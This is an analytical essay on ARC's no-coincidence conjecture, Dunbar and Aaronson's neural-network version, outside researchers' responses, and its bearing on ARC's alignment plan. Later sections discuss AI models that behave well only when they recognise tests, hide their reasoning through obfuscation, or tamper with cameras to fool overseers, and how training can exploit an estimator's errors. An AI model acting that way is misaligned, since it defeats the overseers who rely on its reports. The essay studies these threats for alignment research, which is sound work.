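Q plays the role of ARC's property P, with an all-negative output in place of an output ending in n zeros. Q can hold for a simple reason. For example, if the second row of the last weight matrix is minus the first, then the second output is always minus the first, so the two cannot both be negative. The advice could specify the two rows, and V could compare them.

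Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but offer it as the "correct" analogue of ARC's for neural networks. They think these networks are closer to what matters in practice than reversible circuits are. Their earlier draft, *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, proposed tanh networks as a setting for the conjecture but did not state a formal version.

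### How rare Q is

Q is not rare enough to count as a surprising coincidence when it holds. If the network behaves like a random function, each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On average, one input does so, and Q holds when none does, which has probability about 1/e, or 37%. The probability is the same for a reversible circuit that ignores its first n wires. The paper calls Q rare but does not calculate its probability.

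Reversing the sign of every entry in an input to a tanh network reverses the sign of every output, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the network has no added constants. Tanh networks are therefore not quite random functions. The theorem excludes such pairs of inputs, since one is a multiple of the other, but the conjecture includes them. The probability of Q is still about 1/e, because there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs and each has a 2 × 2⁻ⁿ chance of containing an input with an all-negative output.

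A symmetry leads to the same conclusion without treating the network as a random function. Flipping the sign of every weight in one row of the last matrix flips the sign of one output and leaves the network just as probable. A random network is therefore as likely to miss the all-negative pattern as any other sign pattern, so the probability of Q equals the average share of the 2ⁿ patterns that a random network never produces. For this to be below 1%, random networks would have to produce more than 99% of the patterns on average from only 2ⁿ inputs, so hardly any two inputs could share a pattern. A random function misses about 37% of the patterns, and a network that favours some patterns over others would miss more.

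The conjecture as stated is therefore almost certainly false, because V would have to accept every network with Q, including at least a third of random networks, and also reject 99% of random networks. This problem has nothing to do with explanations. Applying the 99% requirement only to random networks that lack Q, as de Bona did for circuits, removes the contradiction. But V would then have to distinguish the 37% of random networks with Q from the rest, and the no-coincidence principle gives no reason to expect short advice for such a common property.

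Restricting Q to the first n/2 outputs would restore the coincidence. On average, 2^(n/2) inputs would then make all of these outputs negative, and the estimated probability that no input does so would be about e^(−2^(n/2)). For n = 100, this is about e^(−10¹⁵). A network with 40 layers of 32-bit weights takes 12.8 million bits to describe, so there are only about e^8,900,000 such networks, and none should have the revised property by luck. The conjecture would also have to fix the precision of the weights, because with exact real numbers there would be infinitely many networks and V could not read one.

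### What the theorem does not cover

Even for the revised property, the estimate treats a random network as a random function, which the theorem only partly supports. The theorem covers a fixed set of inputs as the width grows, whereas the conjecture concerns 2ⁿ inputs, a number that grows with the width. The outputs on all these inputs cannot be independent, because a network with ℓ layers has only about n²ℓ weights. Its outputs on m inputs consist of nm numbers, and there are more of these numbers than weights once m exceeds about nℓ.

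Reversible circuits have the same limitation, and the argument for them needed only pairs of inputs to be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson point out that random reversible circuits of polynomial size have exponentially small dependence between outputs, whereas the paper establishes only polynomially small dependence for networks. In tanh networks of depth c × ln n, small correlations shrink to about n^(−0.07c) times their original size.

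The depth also has to be a fairly large multiple of log n, but the conjecture allows any multiple. Two inputs of 100 signs that differ in one place have correlation 0.98. Each tanh layer multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by at most 1.18, so it takes at least 20 layers to bring the correlation down to 0.5. Getting from 0.5 to 0.01 takes more than 50 further layers.

#### Width and depth

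The theorem also relies on an approximation from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. The approximation treats a wide network's outputs as normally distributed, with corrections in powers of 1/n, and the paper drops the terms of order 1/n² and beyond. The remaining corrections can grow with depth. According to the earlier draft, they grow at most exponentially, so a width exponential in the depth is probably enough to keep them small. A depth proportional to log n fits this, but the network must also be deep enough for the correlations to decay, and the paper does not show that a single multiple of log n meets both requirements.

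Other researchers have bounded the distance between wide networks and the normal distribution without dropping terms. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) shows that at fixed depth the distance falls as a power of the width. It also proves matching lower bounds in the one-dimensional case, so the distance there is not exponentially small. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (2021) bounds the distance for the whole function instead of for a finite set of inputs. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives a bound that remains useful when depth and width grow together, as they do in the conjecture. These results could replace the approximation, but none makes the dependence exponentially small.

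Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that exponentially small dependence may require exponentially large width. Such a width would make the conjecture trivial. If the inputs are lists of m signs and the width is 2ᵐ, V can run the network on all 2ᵐ inputs in time polynomial in the size of the network, without advice.

#### The number of outputs

Another difficulty is that the conjecture's network has n outputs, where n is the width of its layers. The paper states a corollary that, at sufficiently large width, the distribution of the outputs is exponentially close (in the depth) to that of independent standard normals. This is reasonable for a fixed number of outputs, but the correction term contains a sum over all n² pairs of output neurons.

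The problem appears even with a single input. The n outputs share a variance that depends on the last hidden layer and differs slightly from one random network to another. This difference is hard to detect from one output but shows up across all n. With one hidden layer of tanh neurons, the variance of the average squared output across networks is about 31% larger than it would be for n independent normal variables, and making the network wider doesn't reduce this excess.

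Correlations between inputs also compound across outputs. If the last hidden layer's values for two inputs have correlation r, then the probability that both inputs make n/2 outputs negative is

(1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π)^(n/2).

For n = 100, a correlation of 0.1 makes this 22 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Chance differences between networks of width n typically produce correlations of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 here. For n = 10,000 they are only about 0.01, but they compound over 5,000 outputs, which makes the factor about 60 trillion. Some of these chance correlations are negative, but the positive ones dominate the average. The simple argument from pairs of inputs, which bounds the probability of P for circuits, therefore cannot be copied for these networks, though this does not show that the revised property is common.

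### A version for transformers

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture is about a property that nobody would train a network to have. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post sketched a conjecture about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This is closer to ARC's own example, the low loss of a model such as GPT-4. The commenter thought ARC should aim to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants.

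The sketch starts with a computable process that generates random text with much lower entropy than uniformly random text, so it is much more predictable. The coincidence is that a transformer T has a low average loss when predicting this text. The conjecture is that some deterministic polynomial-time verifier accepts every such T when given suitable advice of polynomial length, while for 99% of transformers, no advice makes the verifier accept.

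The reader left several things unspecified:

- which process generates the text, and whether V receives a description of it;
- how low the loss has to be;
- how to draw the random transformers that make up the 99%;
- what grows, since "polynomial" has no meaning for a single size of network;
- whether low loss is so improbable that no transformer should achieve it by luck.

V cannot simply ignore the advice and test T on a few inputs, because the coincidence concerns only the average loss. A transformer with a low average loss could still do badly on the inputs V tests.

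V can get around this if the advice specifies the input. Suppose there are 1,024 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), so a uniform guess has a loss of 10 bits per token, and that "low" means 3 bits or less. Any transformer whose average loss is at most 3 bits has a loss of at most 3 bits on at least one text. The advice can be that text, and V runs T on it once. If random transformers spread their predictions almost evenly, their loss is close to 10 bits on every text, so no advice makes V accept them. The conjecture is then true, but V's check gives no information about the structure of T.

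Sampling is also a problem. If the process generates text quickly, a verifier that could make random choices could estimate the average loss from random texts without any advice. The sketch avoids this by requiring V to be deterministic. However, most complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can simulate randomised ones with only a polynomial slowdown, using pseudorandom choices. ARC's version about circuits that always output 1 had the same weakness, which the matching sampling principle avoids by requiring a mechanistic estimator.

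In the same discussion, another reader asked whether ARC would accept a lookup table as an explanation of low loss if the network had learned a compressed version of its training data and interpolated between the entries. ARC replied that its best guess at an explanation is a model of the distribution of the network's activations, which would include regularities the network has learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC added that it had not fully worked out this picture.

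The reader objected that a language model's low loss comes mostly from such knowledge and comparatively little from anything like intelligence, so an explanation of the loss might miss the dangerous parts of the model's behaviour. A transformer version of the conjecture would face the same objection, because the coincidence to be explained is the model's low average loss, which rare behaviour hardly affects.

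## Which outside researchers took up the conjecture

ARC wanted complexity theorists to take an interest in its conjecture. A few researchers outside the organisation have worked on it, most of whom already had a connection with ARC or its staff. The most substantial work is Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on random neural networks. Searches of the preprint server arXiv find no papers about the conjecture, not even that one, so there may be others.

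### ARC's appeal to theorists

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) addressed part of its post to theoretical computer scientists. Neyman, who wrote the post, argued that they "ought to find our conjecture really compelling and deep". One reason was that the conjecture weakens NP = coNP in a way ARC considers both natural and new. Another was that a verifier V satisfying the conjecture would check heuristic arguments much as a proof checker checks proofs, so finding one would be a step towards the theory ARC had been looking for since 2022.

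Neyman also noted that ARC's reasons for believing the conjecture are unusual. Complexity theorists usually trust a conjecture because long efforts to refute it have failed. They believe that NP and coNP differ, for instance, largely because nobody has found short certificates for unsatisfiable formulas. ARC instead starts from Gowers's intuition that a fact too unlikely to hold by chance has an explanation.

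Neyman did his PhD in the theory group at Columbia University and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors of theoretical computer science. In the comments under the post, he wrote that many theorists think it is false, though he did not name any or report their arguments. He described the 99% as a lazy way to state a "spicy" conjecture without working out how the resources the verifier needs depend on its error rate.

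### Aaronson and Dunbar

Scott Aaronson has spent most of his career studying the capabilities and limits of quantum computers. In 2022 OpenAI recruited him for a two-year leave to work on alignment. He then received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. Dunbar and Aaronson credit the grant in their paper as "Computational Complexity Theory with AI Alignment", which suggests that it funded the subject in general rather than ARC's conjecture in particular.

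In December 2025, Aaronson published *Theory and AI Alignment*, a post based on a talk he gave that October at a UK AI Security Institute workshop. He said that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical and that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute. He therefore collects individual problems, and he invited the alignment community to treat his group as a sort of consulting shop for theory.

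The no-coincidence conjecture was one of the problems he presented. He thinks theorists can contribute most clearly to mechanistic interpretability by asking what an algorithm can learn in polynomial time from a network's weights that it could not learn by running the network. In the worst case, cryptography can probably hide much of this information. ARC's question interested him because a verifier might still be able to tell a network with a very surprising property from a random one.

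Aaronson credits the question to Paul Christiano, who has since left ARC, rather than to ARC's post. The two had known each other for years and had written a paper together, which *Theory of Computing* published while Christiano was a PhD student at Berkeley. Aaronson, the best-known theorist to work on the conjecture, also calls Neyman a friend and collaborator, so he probably did not need the post to find it.

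His version of the question concerns networks with 2n input bits and n outputs. An all-negative output stands for a catastrophe, such as an AI deciding to kill everyone. Some networks never produce one on any input, and he asks whether a short certificate can distinguish these, with about 99% confidence, from networks with random weights.

This version avoids the main flaw in the conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson published. Their paper allows only n input bits, so a random network has the supposedly rare property more than a third of the time. With 2n input bits, a random function would give about 2ⁿ all-negative outputs on average, and the probability of getting none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is the estimate ARC uses for P. This looks like an oversight that changing the number of input bits would correct.

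Aaronson says that Christiano originally chose reversible circuits because random neural networks were too hard to deal with. In its own account, ARC mentions only the trouble with ordinary Boolean circuits. Aaronson is happy to think about reversible circuits but warns that they may differ from machine-learning models in important ways. He and Dunbar, then an undergraduate at Austin, worked out which neural networks it makes sense to ask Christiano's question about, but did not answer it.

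Aaronson doubts that the conjecture is true. He suspects that a network with the surprising property may, by default, have it for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He offers this as an intuition, without an argument. He and Dunbar took no side in their joint paper, which they hope will inspire further work.

### De Bona, Vaintrob and Westover

Glauber de Bona is the clearest example of someone who took up the conjecture after reading about it. He asked under ARC's post whether the 99% covered circuits that have P, and thought of a way to bring the 99% closer to 100%. The idea was too long for a comment, so he published *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* on 7 March 2025. Hilton and Neyman replied, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he had worked with ARC before.

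Glauber de Bona is probably the computer scientist of that name at the University of São Paulo. FAPESP's *Glauber de Bona*, a profile from the state's research funding agency, says that he took his doctorate there in 2016, held a postdoctoral post at University College London, and now studies ways to reduce existential risks from AI. If so, he already cared about ARC's reasons for asking the question.

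De Bona was inclined to think the conjecture is false, though he expected it to be rather hard to disprove. His argument needs an extra assumption, which he suggested experiments might support.

Vaintrob had a much closer connection with ARC through a work trial. Christiano explained the formal version of the principle to him there, but he did not see its point, and a first skim of ARC's post did not help either. He changed his mind after Aaronson explained it to him. He thought this was probably both because they shared an academic language and because he respected Aaronson too much to expect him to hold silly views.

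Vaintrob in turn helped Aaronson. By then Vaintrob was working on renormalisation, a set of physics techniques for finding simple large-scale behaviour in complicated systems, and hoped to apply it to neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson thank him for directing them to the relevant parts of the book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, which supplied the approximation behind their theorem. Vaintrob did not publish a result about the conjecture for circuits, though he worked with Bhatt on polygons and permanents in the simpler setting.

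Westover did not date his notes, *refuting NCP*, or state his connection with ARC in them. They include comments to someone named Jacob, evidently Hilton, about a draft on triangles, so he was in contact with ARC's staff and had seen unpublished work. His version of the conjecture for circuits requires V to reject only random circuits that lack P, a change de Bona also made. The notes are a collection of attempts that he did not turn into a paper.

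Readers of ARC's post also did some of the work of referees in the comments. One noticed the problem with circuits made only of Toffoli gates. Others asked for a stronger link to neural networks or argued that the principle fails in general. Some of this criticism was useful, but most of it did not lead to further research.

### What outsiders think of the conjecture

Most outside researchers who have given an opinion doubt the conjecture. Aaronson and de Bona lean towards thinking it false, and Westover and Vaintrob doubt the general principle. Neyman's report about theorists also suggests skepticism.

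Few outside researchers have taken up the conjecture, and none of them has refuted it. The theorists Neyman mentioned may have objected to the conjecture itself, or to its resemblance to NP = coNP, which most of them would reject. One reader of the post asked why anyone who doubted NP = coNP should believe the conjecture. ARC had presented the resemblance as part of the conjecture's appeal, but the resemblance may have led some theorists to dismiss it too quickly.

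### How ARC's other questions fared

Aaronson's post also includes a newer question from Neyman, about whether a short summary of a network's training can replace the full record. Let x be a string of n² bits that represents the training data and random choices, and let f be a polynomial-time function that turns x into an n-bit trained model f(x). Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard to compute from f(x) alone. Neyman asked whether an efficient algorithm can always reduce x to a summary, of length proportional to n, from which the same properties are easy to compute.

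Aaronson proposed a counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for a fixed b. Anyone who knows x can also easily calculate the remainder when cˣ is divided by N, for any other number c that shares no factor with N. The remainder of x on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short summary of x that is enough for these calculations. If N = 77 = 7 × 11 and x = 1,000, the summary is 40, and both 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰ leave remainder 23 on division by 77. But nobody knows how to compute such a summary without factoring N, which is believed to be infeasible when the primes are large.

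A quantum computer could factor N, so Aaronson wanted an example that would resist quantum attacks. Geoffroy Couteau, a commenter, suggested using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Aaronson liked the idea, but it requires someone to encrypt a random key and keep the key secret, and he could not see what the equivalent would be in training a model. Another reader shared suggestions from GPT-5. Aaronson said he did not fully understand them, and that the main difficulty was finding properties that depend only on the trained model.

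None of the first 32 comments under Aaronson's post takes up the no-coincidence conjecture. One comment thread is weak evidence, but there is a plausible mathematical reason why the conjecture drew less attention than Neyman's newer question about summaries. A standard cryptographic method, hiding a short piece of information where no efficient algorithm can find it, works on the newer question. The same method does not refute the conjecture, because the hidden information can serve as the advice. A cryptographer can therefore make progress on the newer question in an afternoon, but has no obvious way to start on the conjecture.

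The matching sampling principle is also easier to share. In its 2026 overview, ARC calls this work "great for parcelling out to academics", who can each study the kind of function they know best. ARC suggests that one could extend the algorithm for MLPs to transformers, another could consider Turing machines, and another could work on functions from condensed matter physics. Each new case can be a result in its own right, and anyone can measure whether an estimator beats sampling. The part of the agenda that comes from the no-coincidence principle gives academics no comparable starting point, because ARC still lacks a good example of it.

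ARC's recruiting has shifted in the same way. Aaronson's post ends with a notice from Neyman inviting mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to apply for ten-week research visits. Neyman describes ARC's recent work as competing with sampling to estimate the average output of circuits and neural networks, and does not mention the conjecture.

### Why so few theorists responded

Nobody involved has published an explanation of the modest response, so the reasons below are inferences from what is known about the conjecture and its publication.

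When ARC published the conjecture, it said on LessWrong that it had not worked on it directly for a while but still found it interesting. Outsiders therefore had no active project to join, but ARC's researchers answered questions about the conjecture in some detail.

The form of publication probably mattered too. Theorists usually learn about open problems from papers, conferences and colleagues, but ARC published this one as a blog post, which is how Dunbar and Aaronson had to cite it. ARC knows how to reach theorists. In 2025, Christiano, Hilton and two co-authors published a paper on hidden backdoors in machine-learning models at Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, a leading conference in the field. A conference paper on the conjecture would have had to explain how the conjecture relates to existing work, which the post mentions only briefly.

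Vaintrob's experience suggests that the explanation was another obstacle. He mainly blamed himself for missing the point, but also suggested that a subtle research agenda needs to be explained more carefully. A theorist with no connection to ARC would have had less reason to persist.

ARC expects the conjecture to be independent of ZFC, which may have discouraged people who hoped to prove it. A disproof looks no easier, because it would separate NP from coNP. But complexity theorists often assume statements that nobody can prove, because those assumptions have consequences, for example that some form of encryption is secure or that some problem has no fast algorithm. Nobody has published a consequence of this kind for ARC's conjecture, which seems a stronger reason for the lack of interest than the difficulty of proving it.

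ARC solved the version about triangles, but no obvious sequence of problems leads from it to the conjecture. ARC has also not published a candidate for V, so sceptics have no specific proposal to attack.

Finally, ARC published the conjecture only about twenty months ago, and few theoretical computer scientists work on alignment. At the end of 2025, Aaronson was still recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for fellowships due to start in autumn 2026.

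## What a proof or a disproof would show for AI alignment

ARC wants explanations of neural networks so that developers can estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, and then train it to do so less often. ARC's 2026 overview, whose author says that he speaks only for himself, sets out the plan in four steps:

1. Watch the network during training and detect new structure as training adds it.
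2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the network will meet, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

A catastrophic failure might be a coup, or an attempt to sabotage the training of a newer model that could then stage one. The advantage of the plan is that nobody has to see a failure first. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion requests a day and causes a disaster on one request in a billion. A developer who tests it on a million random requests has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the chatbot will cause about one disaster a day once it is in use. An estimator that works from the network's structure might detect the risk before release.

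### Where the plan depends on the no-coincidence principle

The principle matters most in the second step. ARC's estimators first treat a network's weights as random, and a trained network's behaviour will often differ greatly from the resulting estimate. ARC assumes that every such difference has a structural cause, and that giving the estimator a description of that cause will correct the estimate. If some dangerous behaviour had no describable cause, the estimate would stay uncorrected, and training against it would not remove the behaviour.

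Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, calls the no-coincidence principle "the cornerstone of ARC's agenda" in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. His version adds that the explanation, written in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement it explains.

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he divides the plan into two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. When physicists or mathematicians are surprised by an experiment, such as simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table, they almost always explain it eventually. The second, to which he gives a chance below 50%, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If so, a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation of what the network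 does. At present, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing its weights.

The conjecture concerns only the bet that explanations exist, and it tests that bet in a setting far from the one ARC cares about.

### From random circuits to trained networks

Property P resembles a safety property in that no input from a very large set leads to a forbidden kind of output. The reader of ARC's post who sketched a version for transformers thought that ARC should show that its conjecture implies the result ARC needs, or is even equivalent to it. Nobody has done this, and the most obvious approach fails.

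A network whose weights have finite precision is a finite computation, so one can translate it into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when the network never produces a catastrophic output. The translation uses ARC's method for showing that P is coNP-hard. If the conjecture is true and the network is safe, some advice makes V accept the circuit. But V may also accept the circuit when the network is dangerous, because the conjecture limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, and the translated circuit is very different from a random one. V could accept it just because more of its gates do nothing than in a random circuit.

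Dunbar and Aaronson's version for neural networks avoids the translation but has the same problem. Its 99% requirement applies to networks with random weights, and training makes every network look less random, whether it turns out safe or dangerous. V's verdict would be useful only if V rejected most *trained* networks that are dangerous, and neither version of the conjecture requires that.

The link between the conjecture and the plan is therefore an analogy. ARC expects success with networks because it believes that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. It regards circuits and networks as two special cases, so success with circuits would make this general belief more plausible.

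### Advice that exists and advice that someone can find

Even if the conjecture is true and the advice exists, finding it may be infeasible. Whoever scrambled a circuit can use their record of the scrambling as the advice, but anyone else might have to search an astronomical number of possibilities.

According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. The formal definition is a little weaker, and requires only that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs of the same size that do the same thing. If they are right, someone could rewrite a neural network's weights in this way, since a network is a program, and studying the weights would then be hopeless. Ordinary training is not designed to scramble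 a network, but ARC wants a method that would work even on a network that hides its reasoning.

This is why the plan begins by watching training. Each time the network learns something, ARC wants to add the same thing to the advice. In ARC's example, a model has learned a fact that people don't know, that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the advice contains this fact, the estimated risk of catastrophe will take it into account. ARC thinks it would be infeasible to extract every such fact from a finished model, but probably possible to collect them all during training.

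However, a record of training is less informative than a record of scrambling, which can serve as a proof that the circuit has P. A training record proves only where the weights came from. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so the network has a very short description. But rerunning the training reproduces the same network without telling us any more about how it will behave.

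ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs that produce the network, each longer and faster than the one before, but it has not worked out how these would help an estimator. It also admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. ARC has thus made the least progress on the step that relies most on the no-coincidence principle.

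A further, practical difficulty is that companies often continue training a base model they made earlier, in which case ARC would have missed the beginning of training. Matolcsi thought ARC's position was that this could make the approach fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Why a verdict is less useful than an estimate

When V accepts a circuit, the circuit might have P because of some structure, but the acceptance can be very weak evidence that it does have P. V must accept every circuit that ignores its first n wires, though about 63% of them lack P. For weaker kinds of structure, almost all the circuits that V must accept lack P.

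The plan needs a number because a developer has to distinguish a model that fails once in a billion requests from one that fails once in a trillion, and V would give the same answer for both. Training also makes many small changes to the weights, each of which slightly improves a score, and an answer of "accept" or "reject" doesn't show which changes would help.

A verifier that reads structure would still be useful to ARC, because its advice would have to be in some formal language for describing structure, and an estimator might use the same language. Turning the advice into an estimate is easy in simple cases. For example, if the advice shows that the gates ignore the first n wires, a short calculation raises the estimated probability of P from about e^(−2ⁿ) to about 37%. The conjecture does not require anyone to be able to do this for other kinds of structure.

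Satisfying the matching sampling principle, on which ARC now bases its estimators, would not by itself give ARC V. Suppose the task is to estimate the fraction of inputs ending in n zeros that belong to a zero pair. This fraction is about 2⁻ⁿ for a random circuit and 0 for a circuit with P. Sampling will probably find no zero pair until it has tried about 2ⁿ inputs, so an estimator that always answers 0 does as well as sampling with far fewer samples than that, even though it cannot distinguish the two kinds of circuit. So a disproof of the conjecture would not by itself refute the matching sampling principle.

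### Errors that training can exploit

The conjecture allows V to accept up to 1% of random circuits. Suppose that V accepts the full 1% when n = 100, and that P has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in ARC's random circuits, as researchers have proved for similar ones. Then fewer than one in 10²⁸ of the random circuits that V accepts would have P. Someone who kept drawing random circuits until V accepted one would need about 100 draws, and the accepted circuit would almost certainly lack P.

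Training selects far more strongly than 100 random draws. The last step of ARC's plan trains the network on a score that includes the estimate, so training will favour networks whose risk the estimator underestimates as well as networks that are safe. ARC recognises this and asks for an estimator that is "adversarially robust". Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the agenda, also gives the agenda's target as the worst case. By contrast, Dunbar and Aaronson describe the conjecture as a measure of what methods that look inside a model can do in the average case.

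Half of the conjecture does deal with the worst case, because every circuit with P must have advice, including circuits that an adversary designed. ARC's plan draws on this half. If a network behaves well in tests only because it recognises them, ARC wants there to be a description of that too. The limit on V's mistakes covers only the average case, and a developer who had to trust V's verdict would need a much stricter limit.

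ARC hopes to get robustness from how its estimators divide up a network. A single neuron cannot produce deceptive behavior, but interactions between neurons could. ARC therefore wants to split the estimate into terms that are both simple and uncorrelated, so that they cannot "conspire". This is a design goal, and the conjecture provides no evidence about whether ARC can achieve it.

### Matolcsi's objections

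ARC recommends Matolcsi's essays to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. He is blunter in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, where he concludes after 15 months at ARC that either its research direction is "fundamentally unsound" or he still misunderstands some of the basics. He gives the ambitious plan a probability of about 0%, and recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave it 10–20%.

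Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network, which he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2, for example, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and no analysis of the weights could derive this from anything more basic. An explanation has to take some of these regularities as given, but not too many. If it could take "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, it would be useless for detecting deception.

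ARC's plan at the time was to score explanations by how well they covered the important facts, and to have an automatic search improve the score using a fixed amount of computation. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity connects them. A score that favors deeper explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory. The search could use up its computation on facts the model never learned and not reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

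One proposed remedy was to build a catastrophe detector by giving a weaker but trusted model a very long time to examine each action. The detector would be too slow for everyday use, but the search for explanations could focus on why it rarely raises an alarm. Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for tracing the detector's signal back to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

He also worried about explanations that refer to goals. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock them. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers want to know why the cameras always show the diamond. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond" is a good explanation of the same kind, but it is equally true of an AI that has stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras.

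A reply posted under the essay in 2026, evidently by Christiano, says that ARC has changed its position on the first two points. It no longer allows any fact about a purely computational system to go unexplained. For example, ARC should be able to estimate how much losing its queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, and to do it more accurately than by playing out games. Unexplained facts may come only from data about the outside world, such as what people write after "Barack". ARC also prefers the simplest facts that will do, which counts against accepting "this model always behaves nicely" without explanation, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

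The reply also drops the idea of choosing which phenomena to explain. An explanation would cover everything that training has put into the network, and would have roughly as many parameters as the network itself. The estimator would work out accidental details as it got more computing time.

This answers much of Matolcsi's objection to the old plan, but it makes ARC more dependent on the no-coincidence principle. In 2025 ARC could have decided that a hard-to-explain fact about a network needed no explanation. Now it is committed to explaining all the structure that training adds. The reply admits that the agenda looks "a lot more ambitious" as a result. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

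The vault problem remains. ARC proposed to solve it with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag when a good result came about in an unusual way. The 2026 overview now lists anomaly detection as optional and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. The overview also describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda. As one reader of Christiano's post objected, a complete account of a network's computation does not show which of the network's effects people would count as harmful.

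### If the conjecture is true

The best result for ARC would be a verifier whose advice describes the structure that gives a circuit property P. It would show that one formal language can describe every kind of structure relevant to P. Matolcsi called the prospect of creating such a language for all heuristic arguments in mathematics "truly frightening", so even a version limited to circuits would be an achievement. But it would barely change the odds that ARC's whole plan succeeds. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If his "very likely" means a 90% probability that explanations exist, and the plan requires them, then learning for certain that they exist would raise his 10% only to about 11%, and a proof about circuits would raise it by less.

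Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, this would be evidence that rare behaviours create detectable structure, which makes interpretability feasible. The claim about structure is reasonable for circuits if "detectable" means detectable with advice. But interpretability also requires a way to find the advice, and researchers who examine a finished network don't have one.

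The conjecture could also be true for a reason unrelated to explanations. If someone found a clever sampling method that satisfied both conditions, ARC would learn only that it had chosen the wrong statement. The conjecture would also be true if NP equalled coNP, which hardly anyone expects. ARC would learn far more from that, because every network that never fails on inputs of a given length would then have a short proof that it never fails on them, though finding the proof might still be infeasible.

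ARC has published no candidate for V, but its 2026 view that compression is the best way to describe structure suggests one. For n = 16, specifying one of ARC's random circuits takes about 92,700 bits. V could accept a circuit if the advice is a program that is at least 8 bits shorter than this and prints the circuit within a polynomial time limit. There are so few programs this short that they can print fewer than 1 in 128 of the circuits, so V would reject more than 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

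This V satisfies the conjecture if every large circuit with P can be compressed in this way. Circuits that ignore some of their wires can be compressed, because fewer gates are possible at each position. If P is as rare as it seems, every large circuit with P has a short description, namely its place in an ordered list of all circuits with P. But producing the list takes exponential time, and nobody knows whether a short program can always produce the circuit quickly.

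If every circuit that has P can be produced quickly by some short program, the conjecture is true, but that program may reveal very little about the circuit. V would accept any circuit that a short program can produce quickly, including one produced by training from a short seed, whether or not the circuit had P. An estimator would still need to know what the program implied about the circuit's behaviour.

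### If the conjecture is false

The Alignment Research Center writes that a disproof might cause it to lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction, unless the fault lay in how it had worded the conjecture. How justified this reaction would be depends on the counterexamples.

The counterexamples in a disproof might be highly artificial. The compression verifier shows that a disproof would need, for every polynomial time limit, infinitely many circuits with P that no program within the limit could shorten by even 8 bits. A network like AlphaZero can be compressed, because its training program and seed are much shorter than its weights and produce them in a reasonable time. A language model may be harder to compress this way, since its training text usually takes up more space than its weights.

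Artificial counterexamples would refute the belief that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation that is short and quick to check. ARC would lose its general reason for expecting networks to be explainable. It could still argue that networks are special because researchers can observe how training produces them, and the 2026 plan already relies on this. ARC could then reasonably change direction, but it would not have to.

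Work with smaller aims would more easily survive a disproof. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* asked for a less ambitious version of the agenda, one that improves and tests the assumptions people make when they analyse a model statistically, without aiming at a universal theory of interpretability. This version would not require every circuit with P to have advice. ARC called the comment probably the best critique it had read since it began working on heuristic explanations.

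The more damaging possibility is that the conjecture fails for ordinary circuits, for example if researchers could sample large circuits with P and found that most had no advice. Dunbar and Aaronson interpret a disproof in roughly this way, as evidence that inscrutable circuits "can be common" and that we should expect them inside AI models. But a disproof needs only one missed circuit at infinitely many sizes for each verifier, which does not make such circuits common. Even if most circuits with P were inscrutable, training might rarely produce them, because it builds a network through many small improvements and may favour structure that such improvements can reach. Dunbar and Aaronson's conclusion about AI models would therefore need both a broad failure of the conjecture and evidence that training produces networks of the same kind.

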